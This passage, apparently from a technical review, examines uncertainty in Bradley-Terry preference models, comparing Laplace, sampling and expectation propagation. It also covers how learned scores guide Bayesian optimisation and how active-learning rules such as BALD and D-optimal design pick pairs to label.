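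The last row resembles the example of Benavoli and colleagues, with a wide prior and no contradictory labels. Laplace puts the mean far too low and leaves a 10% probability that chemists dislike extra rings, although they chose the extra ring all ten times. The exact probability is about 0.002%. For the next comparison with a one-ring difference, the probability that they choose the extra ring is 88% under Laplace and 99% under the exact posterior. So Laplace can understate the sd and still give overly cautious predictions, because its mean is too low. The skewness formula also fails here, since it holds only for small corrections, so a value near 1 or above is only a warning.

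Without a prior, the skewness formula becomes (2p − 1)/√(Np(1 − p)) for N labels, so an evenly matched pair produces no skewness. If chemists choose the favourite 80% of the time, the skewness falls to 0.1 after 225 labels. If they choose it 95% of the time, reaching 0.1 takes about 1,700 labels. Noisy human labels therefore produce less skewness than the perfect labels used in simulations.

A Gaussian prior slows the decline in skewness at first because it keeps the posterior nearly symmetric when there are few labels. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and 80% wins, the skewness is 0.16 after 10 labels, 0.13 after 100 and 0.05 after 1,000.

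With many features, the skewness of a score difference with feature difference d is approximately

Σ p_i(1 − p_i)(2p_i − 1)(d_iᵀH⁻¹d)³ / (dᵀH⁻¹d)^(3/2).

The Laplace calculation already provides every term in this formula, so checking the most important candidates takes little extra computation. In a direction that no label informs, the posterior is still the Gaussian prior, so the approximation is exact. The approximation is poor in directions where the prior is wide and there are only a few labels, all of which agree. This tends to happen in a search when a new candidate wins its first few comparisons.

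### The limit with many labels

The decline in skewness is part of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the posterior approaches a Gaussian as labels accumulate. The curvature and third derivative of the log posterior both grow in proportion to N, while sd³ shrinks like N^(−3/2), so the skewness shrinks like 1/√N and higher-order terms shrink faster. The accuracy of the Gaussian depends on the amount of information per parameter, so 5,000 labels may be plenty for ten weights but very few for 2,048.

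The usual proofs of the theorem assume independent observations, but observations become dependent when an algorithm chooses each pair based on earlier answers. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) prove the theorem for this case in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. They assume a fixed set of items, each with its own score, and answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Every pair must also keep receiving some minimum share of the comparisons, and the average information per comparison must converge.

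A search for the best item violates the condition on pairs by design, because it stops comparing items that look poor. Some of the selection rules in the study also violated it but still recovered the rankings. The condition is stronger than necessary, because comparing A with B and B with C also determines the gap between A and C. But the theorem does not cover an item that the search dropped after three losses. That item's posterior may be permanently skewed, which matters if the search dropped it by mistake.

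### Sampling the exact logistic posterior

The skew Gaussian process applies to Gaussian label noise. Bradley-Terry labels are logistic, and their exact posterior has no such formula. Jayasinghe and colleagues sample it with a technique called Pólya-Gamma augmentation, which uses the identity

σ(g) = ½ e^(g/2) × average of e^(−ωg²/2).

The average is over a positive random number ω with a particular distribution, the Pólya-Gamma. For any fixed ω, the logarithm of the expression is quadratic in g, as it would be for a Gaussian. For a linear score with a fixed prior precision λ, the sampler repeats two steps:

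1. For each label, draw ω_i from a Pólya-Gamma distribution that depends on the current gap θ·d_i.
2. Draw θ from a Gaussian with precision matrix Λ = Σ ω_i d_i d_iᵀ + λI and mean Λ⁻¹(½ Σ d_i).

The values of θ eventually follow the exact posterior. Λ has the same form as H, with the random ω_i in place of p_i(1 − p_i), so each round takes about as much computation as one Newton step. Finding the MAP estimate usually takes fewer than ten steps, while a sampler needs thousands of rounds, so sampling takes hundreds of times more computation. This is still feasible for a last layer with a few hundred features. The draws can directly replace Laplace draws of the scoring function.

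Sampling becomes impractical when an algorithm must compute the posterior for each possible answer to every question before choosing which one to ask. Jayasinghe and colleagues calculate that this would take 90 sampling runs for 10 items and 380 for 20, with one run for each of the two possible answers to every pair. For this step they replace sampling with Gaussian updates, and they use MacKay's approximation for the probability of each answer. They compare their model with another Bayesian method but not with Laplace, so their results don't show how much exact sampling improves on Laplace.

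### Expectation propagation, a middle course

Expectation propagation also produces a Gaussian, but one fitted to the posterior's mean and variance instead of the height and curvature of its peak. It replaces each label's factor in turn with a Gaussian factor that gives nearly the same mean and variance, and repeats until the factors stop changing. This usually corrects the misplaced mean, but it can't correct the shape. In the last row of the table, even a Gaussian with the exact mean and sd would put a 4% probability below zero. In their examples, Benavoli and colleagues found that Laplace tended to understate the uncertainty and expectation propagation to overstate it.

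The same paper compares running times for classification problems with 1,000 to 4,500 data points. Laplace was fastest, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a general-purpose sampler, was slowest. Drawing about 3,000 samples with the skew formula took less time than expectation propagation once there were more than 2,200 points. The exact method beat both approximations in searches on six test functions. The differences tended to be smaller when every fourth observation was a direct measurement of the function instead of a comparison. If all the observations are measurements with Gaussian noise, the posterior is Gaussian, so all three methods agree.

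The largest accuracy test covers ordinary classification. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) used 124 datasets and scored each prediction in bits, where 1 means a certain and correct answer and 0 means guessing. With an ordinary Gaussian-process prior, the exact posterior averaged 0.557, expectation propagation 0.542 and Laplace 0.512. Laplace picked the right class 86.3% of the time and expectation propagation 85.9%, so Laplace's lower score came mainly from worse probabilities. The exact posterior outperformed expectation propagation on datasets with a strongly skewed posterior, and the two performed about equally on the rest.

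Many researchers still choose Laplace. *DT-PBO* (2025), which fits preferences with a small decision tree, notes that the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process but uses Laplace for its "computational simplicity". That choice is easy to defend for a small tree, because many labels inform each of its few scores. Sampling is worth the extra time for a flexible function with a wide prior and twenty labels, where Laplace is harder to defend.

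### When the model itself is wrong

Even exact sampling gives the wrong uncertainty if the Bradley-Terry assumptions are false. H⁻¹ is the right covariance only because, under the model, the curvature of the loss equals the variance of its slope. Each label contributes (1 − p_i)d_i to the slope. If the labels are independent and follow the model, the variance of the total is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)d_i d_iᵀ, which is also the curvature. The two matrices differ if either assumption fails, and more data will not remove the difference.

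Suppose the slope has covariance G. An error in the slope shifts the estimate by H⁻¹ times that error, so the covariance of the estimate is

H⁻¹ G H⁻¹.

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula. It reduces to H⁻¹ if G equals H. You can estimate G by adding up the contributions (1 − p_i)d_i within each group of related labels, such as all the labels from one chemist, then multiplying each group's total by its transpose and summing over the groups.

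For example, ten chemists each compare molecules that differ by one ring, and eight prefer the extra ring. Someone mistakenly enters every answer ten times. Without a prior, the fitted weight is still log 4 = 1.386, but H is 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16, so the Laplace sd is 0.25. Each of the eight chemists contributes 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the slope, and each of the other two contributes −10 × 0.8 = −8. G is the sum of the squares of these contributions, 8 × 4 + 2 × 64 = 160, so the sandwich sd is √160/16 = 0.79, the correct value for ten independent labels. H⁻¹ remains ten times too small however many chemists join. Treating the 100 entries as separate groups would give G = 16 and a sandwich sd of 0.25 again, which is another reason to record who gave each label.

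G is zero in any direction without labels, so the sandwich variance is zero there too. In a search, the scores of the least familiar candidates would then appear to have no uncertainty. Adding λI to G restores the prior variance of 1/λ in those directions. The estimate of G is also unreliable when there are only a few groups.

The score can be wrong even when the covariance is correct. Suppose chemists choose the molecule with one extra ring 90% of the time, but the one with three extra rings only 60% of the time, because so many rings make it hard to dissolve. A score proportional to the number of rings cannot fit both rates. With 100 labels of each kind, the fitted weight is 0.30, which predicts 57% for one extra ring and 71% for three. The sandwich formula raises the weight's sd only from 0.069 to 0.075. More labels would shrink either sd towards zero without improving the predictions.

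The fitted weight also depends on which pairs the chemists see. It would be 2.20 if they saw only one-ring pairs and 0.14 if they saw only three-ring pairs. So when the model is wrong, an algorithm that chooses its own pairs changes the score it is learning.

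## Guiding an optimiser with a preference model, tested on simulated experts

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to a function that is expensive to evaluate. For example, the input may be a molecule and the function its potency, which a laboratory can test only after making the molecule. A probabilistic model, often a Gaussian process, predicts the function from the measurements so far and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function uses these estimates to rank the candidates, the laboratory measures the top one, and the computer refits the model. A score learned from pairwise labels can be used at several points in this loop, and the choice of point determines whether later measurements can correct the score if it is wrong.

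### The score as the only objective

No instrument measures the appeal of a web page, so a search for the most appealing one has only people's choices to go on. It looks for the x with the highest r(x). González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, judge each candidate by its average chance of beating a random opponent,

C(x) = average over x′ of σ(r(x) − r(x′)).

Since σ(r(x) − r(x′)) increases with r(x), the item with the highest C also has the highest score. C depends only on differences between scores, so the shared uncertainty that inflates the standard deviation of a single score cancels.

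The most successful method from González and colleagues starts each pair by drawing one function from the posterior and taking the candidate with the highest C under that draw. It then chooses the opponent for which the chance of winning is most uncertain. They tested this on four standard functions with one or two inputs, using simulated answers with logistic noise. Over 20 runs of 200 comparisons, it did better than both random pairs and an older method that chose pairs greedily. A rival method that treated about a thousand grid points as unrelated items needed roughly 4,000 comparisons to come close to converging. The Gaussian process had a good solution after 200, because each answer also gave information about neighbouring points. However, its input is a pair of items, which doubles the number of dimensions and makes larger problems hard.

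People often find it easier to judge the results of an experiment than its settings. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, therefore learn a score r over measured outcomes. If y(x) is the outcome of design x, the search maximises the average of r(y(x)) over the remaining uncertainty in y and r. The labels remain useful if the equipment changes, as long as people still want the same outcomes.

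### Adding the score to a measured objective

A drug company may have both a computer estimate f(x) of how tightly a molecule binds and a chemist with opinions. The simplest combination is

f(x) + γ r(x),

where γ is an exchange rate between the two. The score is in units of log-odds. With γ = 1, the search would give up one unit of binding for a molecule that the chemist prefers at odds of 2.7 to 1.

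This exchange rate varies with the scale of the score, which depends on the label noise and, if the chemist never makes a mistake, on the number of labels. In the one-weight example with a prior sd of 1, the fitted gap rises from 1.63 after ten wins out of ten to 3.36 after a hundred out of a hundred, so the chemist's influence on the search would double with γ unchanged.

A fixed γ also leaves a permanent error if the score is only meant as a hint about f. Suppose that with one input, f falls away from its peak at x_f as −½a(x − x_f)², and the score falls away from its own peak at x_r as −½b(x − x_r)². The sum is highest at

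x = (a x_f + γ b x_r)/(a + γ b).

If a and b are equal and γ is 1, the search settles halfway between the true peak and the chemist's guess. More measurements of f don't help, since the formula already assumes that f is known exactly. Reducing γ to 0.1 moves the result to about 9% of the way from the true peak to the guess.

### Letting measurements correct the score

Another option is to use the score as an extra input to the model of f, which then predicts f from both x and r(x). The model can learn from the measurements whether a high score goes with a high f, a low f or neither. *Enhanced Bayesian Optimization via Preferential Modeling of Abstract Properties* (A V, Shilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft shield made of two plates. An engineer cannot put a number on how well the first plate shatters debris, or how well the second absorbs the fragments, but can say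 which of two designs does each better. The method fits a separate Gaussian process to each property with the Laplace approximation and uses its mean as an input to the model of f.

The sd enters through the lengthscale, which sets how far apart two inputs must be before the model treats their outputs as unrelated. A V and colleagues make the lengthscale of each score proportional to its sd, so a difference in score between two designs hardly matters when both scores are uncertain. As a side effect, the formula weakens the prior correlation between the values of f at a familiar design and an unfamiliar one. If one lengthscale is ten times the other, that correlation is multiplied by at most 0.45, even if the predicted scores are equal. The model therefore becomes less certain about f at unfamiliar designs, which makes a search that favours uncertainty even more likely to try them.

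To guard against misleading experts, the program also keeps an ordinary model without the scores, and at each step uses whichever model has the higher predictive likelihood. The method beat standard Bayesian optimisation on three synthetic functions and two battery-manufacturing datasets. But the simulated experts knew a great deal, since they compared designs on the synthetic functions by terms closely related to those in the function's formula, and on the batteries by actual measurements, without error.

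An expert's opinion can also act as a prior over where the optimum lies. *ColaBO*, a 2024 framework that *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes, draws many possible functions from the model and gives more weight to those whose best points match the expert's belief. In symbols,

p(f given the belief) ∝ p(f) π(x_f),

where x_f is the best point of f and π(x) is how plausible the expert finds an optimum at x. A fitted score could supply π(x), for example as exp(r(x)) up to a constant. Once the measurements have pinned down f, all the draws peak in nearly the same place, and the belief stops mattering. *ColaBO* takes the belief only once, at the start, so it has no natural way to use labels that arrive later.

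Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026), in *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, treat each comparison as noisy evidence about f itself. In Bradley-Terry form, the expert would prefer a to b with probability σ((f(a) − f(b))/s), where s measures the expert's noise. No γ is needed because comparisons and measurements update the same function. The acquisition function weighs the cost of a comparison against the cost of an experiment. The method needed substantially fewer experiments when comparisons were cheap, and did about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation when they were costly or noisy. The assumption that comparisons reflect f fails if f measures potency and a chemist rejects a potent molecule because it looks toxic.

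### Weighting what a generator proposes

A search can also change how often a generator produces each item, instead of choosing a single best one. Let q(x) be the proposal distribution, from which the generator draws its candidates before the score has any influence. The reweighted distribution is

p(x) ∝ q(x) exp(r(x)/β).

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with q as the prior and the exponential of the score as the evidence. With β = 1, dividing the formula for a by the formula for b gives

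p(a)/p(b) = q(a)/q(b) × e^(r(a) − r(b)).

The last factor is the Bradley-Terry odds that a person prefers a to b, so the judge's odds simply multiply the generator's. A smaller β gives the judge more influence, as in this example with three molecules:

| Molecule | Probability under q | Score | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Uncommon | 0.09 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
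| Rare | 0.01 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

The same distribution solves a problem familiar from training language models against a reward model, which is to maximise

(average of r under p) − β KL(p‖q).

Here KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average under p of log(p(x)/q(x)) and measures how far p has moved from q. To see why the reweighted distribution maximises the objective, call it p* and let Z be the sum of q(x)exp(r(x)/β) over all items. Then r(x) = β log(Z p*(x)/q(x)). Substituting this turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(p‖p*), which is largest when p equals p*. Without the KL term, the best p would put all its probability on the item with the highest score, even if that score were wrong.

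The proposal distribution limits the damage from such mistakes. If the generator proposes a bizarre molecule a million times less often than an ordinary one, the bizarre molecule's score must be higher by β log(1,000,000), or about 13.8β, before the two become equally common. That takes an error of 13.8 when β = 1, but only 1.4 when β = 0.1.

### A bonus, a random draw or a penalty

Whichever role the score has, the search also needs a rule for using its sd. Suppose molecule A's lead over the best molecule so far has a mean of 2 and an sd of 0.2, while molecule B's lead has a mean of 1.5 and an sd of 1.5. An optimistic search ranks them by the mean plus a multiple of the sd, called an upper confidence bound. With a multiple of 1, B ranks higher, at 3.0 to A's 2.2. A cautious search subtracts the sd instead, which puts A higher, at 1.8 to B's 0. Thompson sampling would choose B about 37% of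 the time if the two leads are independent.

Optimism makes sense when someone will label the chosen item and the search will continue. Testing B uses one trial, but even a bad result provides information, and a good one benefits every later step. Thompson sampling also suits this situation, and it has an advantage when a laboratory tests many molecules at once. Separate draws tend to pick different molecules, whereas an upper confidence bound can fill the whole batch with near-copies of one.

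Exploring has no value after the last label is collected. If the posterior is right, and gains and losses count equally, the best final choice is the item with the highest posterior mean. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulate assistive robots, fit a Laplace posterior to the choices of 30 simulated users, and pick each user's final robot settings by the posterior mean. They have not yet tried the method on people.

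Penalising uncertainty requires a further reason. One is that the harm from a bad choice outweighs the benefit of a good one, as with a toxic drug. Another is that the sd may be too small for unfamiliar items, which a hard search for high scores tends to select. The section on language-model answers reports how much a penalty helps in practice.

Exponential weighting can add a bonus by accident. It may seem natural to average the weight exp(r/β) over the posterior. But if r is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, that average is

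exp((m + v/(2β))/β),

so each item gets a bonus of v/(2β). With β = 0.5, the bonus is 0.04 for A and 2.25 for B. If the generator proposes both equally often, B becomes about 31 times as common as A, whereas using the means alone would make A 2.7 times as common as B. A cautious search should therefore subtract its penalty from m before taking the exponential.

### An expert who answers now and then

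*How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, 2024) tested the additive form with Thompson sampling. The intended setting was self-driving laboratories, where robots run experiments that a program selects. Earlier methods needed a large set of preferences before the search began, or made the search wait for an expert at every step. This method instead runs two processes in parallel. One carries out ordinary Bayesian optimisation, while the other asks the expert to compare pairs of items that the laboratory has already measured and updates the preference model whenever an answer arrives.

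The preference model is a small neural network with a Bradley-Terry likelihood and a Laplace posterior. At each step, the optimiser draws a function f̂ from its model of the objective and a scoring function r̂ from the preference model, and then measures the x with the highest

f̂(x) + γ r̂(x).

Kristiadi and colleagues set γ to 1 throughout. They modelled the objective with either a Gaussian process or a second Laplace-approximated network. In the basic setting, each step had a 0.1 probability of adding three new labels, or about 30 labels per hundred steps.

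The main test used four standard functions: Ackley, Lévy and Rastrigin with ten inputs each, and Hartmann with six. The simulated expert preferred whichever point was closer to the true optimum. With the Gaussian process, these preference labels made the search significantly better on all four functions, even though the expert gave fewer than 100 on average. More frequent labels made the results less variable. The labels mostly helped the network-based search too, but made it worse on Hartmann. Choosing the pairs by a standard active-learning rule did worse than choosing them at random (see the next section).

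In a second test, the simulated expert's preferences conflicted with the objective. The expert preferred points at a distance from the origin of about 100 for Ackley and 22 for Lévy. The paper places both optima at the origin. The standard ten-input Lévy function has its optimum at a distance of 3.2, but that is still far from 22. The labels moved the search outwards, and the effect was stronger when they arrived with probability 0.25 instead of 0.1.

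The last test used the drug-discovery datasets Kinase, AmpC and D4. The objective was the docking score, a computer estimate of how well a molecule binds to a protein. The labels came from the network that Choung and colleagues had fitted to the choices of 35 Novartis chemists. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that a few labels at irregular times are enough to steer the search here too.

### How much the simulated expert gave away

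The main test shows that the machinery works, but its expert is far better than any real one. If the expert says that a is closer to the optimum than b, the optimum must lie on a's side of the plane halfway between them. Every label therefore rules out one side of a plane with certainty. The score is also very easy to learn. Writing x* for the optimum, the expert's preference for a over b depends on

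|b − x*|² − |a − x*|² = 2x*·(a − b) − (|a|² − |b|²).

This is linear in the ten coordinates and the squared length, so a score with eleven weights could represent the expert exactly, and its maximum would be the solution to the problem. Ackley and Rastrigin are hard because they have many local optima, but the expert in effect replaces each with a smooth function that has only one.

The labels were also free of noise. If one answer in five were wrong at random, a label would carry at most 0.28 bits of information instead of one, so the search would need between three and four times as many labels. The simulated experts also knew where the optimum was, which a real chemist who needed Bayesian optimisation would not.

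The docking test is more realistic because the chemists' preferences were not built around the best docking score. But its labels came from a fitted network that always gives the same answer to the same pair, whereas the real chemists sometimes contradicted themselves. No chemist looked at the molecules the search found, so it is unclear whether the steering improved them.

It is also unclear what the Laplace approximation contributed, because none of the tests replaced the draw r̂ with the posterior mean, which might have worked equally well. Drawing from an uncertain score makes the search explore, but in this design measuring f at the chosen point provides no information about r. The preference model learns from that point only if it later appears in a labelled pair. At 0.3 pairs per step, there are only 0.6 places in labelled pairs per new measurement, so many of the explored points never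 get a label.

### Should the expert's weight shrink?

Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the loss on Hartmann to the fixed γ. They suggest, but did not test, reducing γ as measurements accumulate, so that the search gradually relies more on the experiments than on the expert's guess.

The formula for the peak of the sum supports the idea, but the idea can't be the whole explanation, because the Gaussian process used the same γ on Hartmann and improved. Perhaps the network-based search was already good enough on Hartmann that the error in the score did more harm than the score did good. The range of the function may also matter. Hartmann's values span only about 3.3, against more than 20 for Ackley, so unless the software rescales them, a score in log-odds has much more influence on Hartmann.

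A schedule for γ can come from the uncertainties themselves. Suppose the score has been converted into the units of f and is an independent estimate of it. If the estimate from measurements has variance v_f and the one from the expert has variance v_r, the best combination gives the expert a weight of

v_f/(v_f + v_r).

When both variances are 1, the expert's weight is 0.5. After measurements reduce v_f to 0.1, the weight falls to 0.09. The weight is calculated separately for each candidate, so the expert keeps some influence in unmeasured regions.

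However, γ should shrink only if the score is a hint about f. In the conflicting-expert test, the score represents a separate goal, such as a chemist's preference for molecules that are easy to make. More measurements of potency don't make that goal less important, but shrinking γ would eventually remove its influence on the search. The right schedule therefore depends on which kind of preference the labels express, and a chemist's answers may well mix the two.

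### Searches with real people

*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) reports that experts on complex tasks resist labelling many random pairs. Its method lets them first mark the ranges of settings they consider promising, then draws pairs only from those ranges. The search can still look elsewhere, so a wrong guess about the range does less harm. *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022) used 100 comparisons from each simulated expert but asked real participants only 25 questions, to avoid boring them. It also varied the accuracy of the simulated experts down to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

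Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test with a chemist in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*. They searched a library of 100,000 molecules for drugs that act on two proteins, EGFR (a target in cancer treatment) and DRD2 (a dopamine receptor in the brain). The score is a Gaussian process with a Bradley-Terry likelihood and a Laplace posterior. Its inputs are a molecule's properties, which for EGFR were binding strength, weight, lipophilicity (how readily it dissolves in fat) and half-life. One chemist compared 2,200 pairs, 200 per round, in about ten hours. A model fitted to such comparisons predicted the preferred molecule in 80% of held-out EGFR pairs.

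The library contained 37 known drugs or late-stage candidates for EGFR and 58 for DRD2. After examining 6% of the library, the search guided by the chemist had found up to 16 of the EGFR compounds and 37 of the DRD2 compounds. Random selection would find about two and three, respectively. For EGFR, a search for binding strength alone found 22% of the known drugs, compared with about 42% for the guided search. For DRD2, the binding-only search had found none after 1,200 molecules, while the guided search had found about 60%.

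These are large differences, but they come from one chemist, with two runs for EGFR and one for DRD2. The guided search also had both the chemist's answers and several properties that the binding-only search lacked, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Dang and colleagues confirmed on the same library that those properties differ between known drugs and other molecules. A fixed formula combining the same properties might have found many of the drugs without any labels, and would have been a useful control.

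The main runs made little use of the Laplace uncertainty, selecting the molecules with the highest predicted score except for a random choice about 5% of the time. On synthetic preferences, Dang and colleagues also tried upper confidence bounds, Thompson sampling and several other rules, and results improved over the course of the search with all of them. The results with the real chemist are therefore evidence that a fitted score can guide a search, but they barely test the score's standard deviation.

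*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's choices to search for an image they have in mind but can't quite produce with a text prompt. In each of 50 rounds, the program shows four variations and the person picks the closest one or several. When the person picks one, the model applies Luce's rule, with e^(r) as the value of each image. The next images lie around the line between the best guess so far and the point with the highest expected improvement. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the current best, counting a failure as zero. This criterion favours uncertain candidates, much as an uncertainty bonus does.

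Thirty volunteers then judged which methods had come closest to the target, scoring the best 1, the second best 2 and the rest 3. The search guided by a person averaged 1.31. The same search guided by LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two images look, averaged 2.36, although LPIPS had direct access to the target. The person's choices also gave a better final LPIPS value, 0.55 against 0.59, where lower is better. This is surprising because the other search optimised LPIPS directly, so some of the difference may be due to chance or to the way the search handles its feedback.

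After 50 rounds, choosing between two images gave an LPIPS of 0.68, much worse than the 0.55 for four images and 0.54 for six. With ten images, LPIPS rose to 0.64, which Rajagopalan and colleagues attribute to less reliable choices when people have too many options. A choice among four images yields up to two bits of information, compared with one for a pair, which matters because the person's time is the scarce resource. Some searches still stalled near the target, where the images were about equally good and the person's choices no longer gave the program a clear direction.

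## Using the uncertainty to choose which pairs to label

People can answer only so many questions, and the model may already be able to predict the answer for a pair picked at random. Active learning uses the current posterior to choose the next pair. A selection rule scores every candidate pair, and the person compares the two items in the pair with the highest score.

### What the rules calculate

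Let g be the score gap between two items, with mean m and variance v under the posterior. The simplest rule picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. It ranks pairs by the entropy of the predicted probability p,

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. Entropy does not separate epistemic uncertainty from label noise. If a chemist had to compare a molecule with itself, the answer would be a coin toss with an entropy of 1 bit, but it would carry no information about the scores.

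Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) subtracts the noise:

expected information = h(average of σ(g)) − average of h(σ(g)),

where both averages are over the posterior. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be if we knew the gap exactly. The difference is the average number of bits that the answer provides about the score. For a molecule compared with itself, both terms are 1, so the difference is 0.

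Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, derive a formula for Gaussian label noise, so a computer can evaluate many pairs without sampling. If the noise in a difference has an sd of 1, the expected information is approximately

h(Φ(m/√(1 + v))) − √(c/(c + v)) exp(−m²/(2(c + v))), with c = π ln 2/2 ≈ 1.09.

The version printed in the paper uses half this value of c, which must be a mistake. It would give 0.23 bits for a pair whose gap we already know is exactly 1, even though we have nothing left to learn about it.

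Another rule picks the pair whose win probability σ(g) has the largest variance. With an ensemble, this is the variance of the networks' predictions, which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*.

D-optimal design comes from the statistics of experiments. It maximises the determinant of the Fisher information, Σ p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ, which is the part of H that comes from the labels. Including the prior gives the determinant of H itself. The volume of the region of plausible weights is proportional to 1/√det H, so a larger determinant means a smaller region. One new label multiplies det H by

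1 + p(1 − p)v, where v = dᵀH⁻¹d.

For a single question, the rule therefore picks the pair with the largest p(1 − p)v. BALD gives almost the same ranking when v is small, because the expected information is then about 0.72 p(1 − p)v bits. The variance of the win probability is about [p(1 − p)]²v, so ranking by that variance penalizes pairs with p near 0 or 1 more heavily.

All of these rules are meant to improve the score or its predictions in general, but a search only has to find the best item. González and colleagues' duelling Thompson sampling uses one posterior draw to pick the first item. The second can be a strong item or one whose comparison with the first is hard to predict. Most labels go to likely winners, and the order of the poor items stays uncertain.

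### A close contest with little to learn

Suppose a chemist could compare any of three pairs of molecules. Chemists have already compared the first pair about 400 times, and each molecule won half the time. They have compared the second pair much less often. They know very little about the third pair, although one of its molecules is probably much better than the other.

| Pair | Gap: mean, sd | Predicted chance that the favourite wins | Entropy (bits) | BALD (bits) | Variance of win probability | p(1 − p)v |
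|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied tie | 0, 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 0.0025 |
| Moderate favourite | 1, 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.034 | 0.0094 | 0.049 |
| Strong but uncertain favourite | 3, 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.063 | 0.0083 | 0.065 |

The entropy rule picks the tied pair, which is the least informative by every other measure. The next answer for that pair is unpredictable, but after 400 comparisons one more would hardly change the estimate. BALD and D-optimal design pick the pair with the strong favourite. The favourite will probably win, but a loss would change the scores a lot. The variance rule picks the pair with the moderate favourite by a narrow margin.

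None of these numbers depends on whether the molecules are good. If both molecules in the third pair are poor, comparing them does almost nothing to help find the best molecule.

### Choosing a batch

Retraining after every label can be slow, so researchers often ask for labels in batches. Scoring a whole batch by the determinant then has an advantage over scoring each pair separately, because it gives higher scores to varied batches. For example, suppose H is the identity matrix in two dimensions and each question adds 1 to the precision in its direction. Two questions in the same direction give a determinant of 3 × 1 = 3, while two at right angles give 2 × 2 = 4.

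Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) ranks pairs individually. It adds up the Fisher information of all the candidate pairs to get a matrix M, then ranks each pair by how fast the determinant of M would change with that pair's weight. This amounts to ranking by p(1 − p)dᵀM⁻¹d, which favours pairs whose members differ in unusual ways. Similar pairs lower each other's rank by adding to M, but the method can still select two that are nearly identical.

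Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for selecting pairs. They used two public sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. A gold scorer supplied the labels. In each round, they used a rule to select 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000, then retrained a small network on all the labels so far. They then measured how well the network ranked 500 answers to each test prompt, and how good its top-ranked answer was.

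D-optimal design on the last layer did best on both measures and varied less between runs than the other rules. Smaller batches also helped. Allowing pairs of answers to different prompts improved every rule, especially the entropy rule. But the labels were simulated, and people may find it much harder to compare answers to two unrelated questions, which could cancel the gain.

Bıyık and colleagues tested their information rule on ten people, who taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different values and then compared pairs of shots. After 15 comparisons, the model predicted an average of 74% of each person's later choices when the rule had picked the pairs, compared with 62% when the pairs were random. People also rated the robot's final shot higher when the rule had picked the pairs, at 6.9 out of 9 compared with 5.1. The study is small, with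 five test questions per person, but the final shot directly tests what a search would find. The rule may suit people because the second term in BALD favours questions they can answer with confidence.

### Duelling Thompson sampling with a neural network

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* combines duelling Thompson sampling with last-layer Laplace on a Bradley-Terry network. After drawing the first item, the method gives every possible opponent the number

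α × strength + (1 − α) × variance of the win probability.

The method first standardizes each quantity by subtracting its mean over the candidates and dividing by its standard deviation. It selects strong opponents when α = 1 and uncertain ones when α = 0.

The first tests involved finding the minimum of the Rosenbrock function, which lies in a narrow, curved valley. The baseline was a Gaussian process that also used the Laplace approximation, and each run had a ten-hour limit. In two dimensions, the network's final error was 44% lower than the baseline's on average over five runs. The baseline completed only about 850 comparisons within the time limit. In five dimensions, the network reached the baseline's final error 200 comparisons sooner, after using 20% of its budget.

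In ten dimensions, the baseline ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the network completed all 4,000. In 50 dimensions, only the network was practical, and it was still improving when time ran out. In a separate two-dimensional test with 38 runs and α ranging from 0 to 1, an even mix (α = 0.5) needed the fewest comparisons.

These results favour the network, but they do not show that choosing pairs by uncertainty helped, because no version of the network was trained on randomly chosen pairs. The memory failure is also odd, because a Gaussian process fitted to 650 comparisons involves at most 1,300 points. A 1,300 by 1,300 matrix takes about 14 megabytes, and the machine had 13 gigabytes. The particular software probably caused the failure, not a basic limit of Gaussian processes.

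The language-model test does have a random control. Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, generated candidate answers to public prompts, and PairRM served as the gold scorer. The table gives the fitted reward model's accuracy on new pairs.

| Choice of pairs | 1,400 labels, mean of three runs | 3,500 labels, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| α = 0, uncertain opponents | 59.6% | 58.7% |
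| α = 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| α = 1, strong opponents | 59.3% | 63.5% |

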